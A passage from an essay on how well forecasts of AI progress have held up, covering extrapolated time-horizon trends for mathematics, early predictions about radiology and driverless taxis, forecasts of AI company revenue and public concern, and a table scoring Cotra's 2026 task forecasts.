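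An ordinary trend would not necessarily have produced the right date. Suppose the Navier–Stokes problem would take a mathematician 1,000 working years (an invented figure). A trend that starts from METR's 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in 2031. The time-horizon trend comes from software, and its level was evidently wrong for mathematics by at least five years of progress.

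A first-principles estimate could have given almost any probability. By the end of 2024, people had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 165 years. If the forecaster measures effort in calendar time, the Pareto formula with α set to 1 gives a 1.2% chance of a proof in the next two years. If the forecaster measures effort by the amount of reasoning, and expects AI to multiply the total tenfold, the chance is 90%, or 29% with Cotton-Barratt's α of 0.15. The tenfold increase is a guess made in hindsight, but it shows that the formula is little help until the forecaster has chosen the right measure of effort.

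### Forecasts that came too early

AI's famous successes in mathematics came sooner than forecast, but many other forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Reading scans is only part of the job, and a system that does it well still needs approval, buyers and someone to take responsibility for its mistakes. Also in 2016, Ford promised a fleet of fully driverless taxis by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company that was developing the technology. Prototypes were already driving on public roads at the time of the promise, so this forecast failed on a near task.

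The AI Digest forecasters also expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. An older Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had a similar pattern. According to an analysis that Open Philanthropy published, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

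Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, an exception to the pattern of underestimating what AI can do and overestimating its effects. AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. For the end of 2026, superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the two companies passed by July.

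Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he finds none. The revenue figures are compatible with this, since $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output. But a prediction that things will stay the same is usually right over two years, so this success is little evidence that the same people could have predicted when a change would come.

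### Distance and waiting time

Forecasts for near tasks mostly covered a year or two and used trends, while those for distant tasks mostly covered decades and came from expert judgement. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of a task's distance. Some of the failures blamed on distance may be due to the longer time span or the method.

Expert judgement about distant AI can be very unreliable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, with incentives for accuracy. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters put the arrival of "advanced AI" at 2060 and experts put it at 2046. In a later survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that AI would be transformative by 2070, defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. They gave the same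 event only a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the probability can't fall when the deadline is later.

First-principles methods have hardly been tested, because the dates from Cotra's biological anchors and Erdil's calculation are still years away, and exploratory engineering usually gives no date. The failed forecasts in mathematics are evidence against polling experts, but they don't show that a careful estimate of resources would have done better.

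The most useful evidence on distance alone comes from ten forecasts that Cotra made in January 2026 and scored that August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). For each of five fields, she chose a task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. AI hadn't yet done most of these tasks, so many were distant, but the forecasts covered less than a year.

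| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
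| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper worthy of a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had probably done three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. The paper task was ambiguous because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to publish them. Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her forecasts were still no worse than the benchmark forecasts for the same year, and better than Todd's.

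Ten tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Cotra notes that she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Still, the results suggest that an informed person can judge a distant task reasonably well when the date is only months away. Brown and his colleagues are a counterexample, since they knew more about their model than anyone else but expected no solutions in the week that it solved Navier–Stokes.
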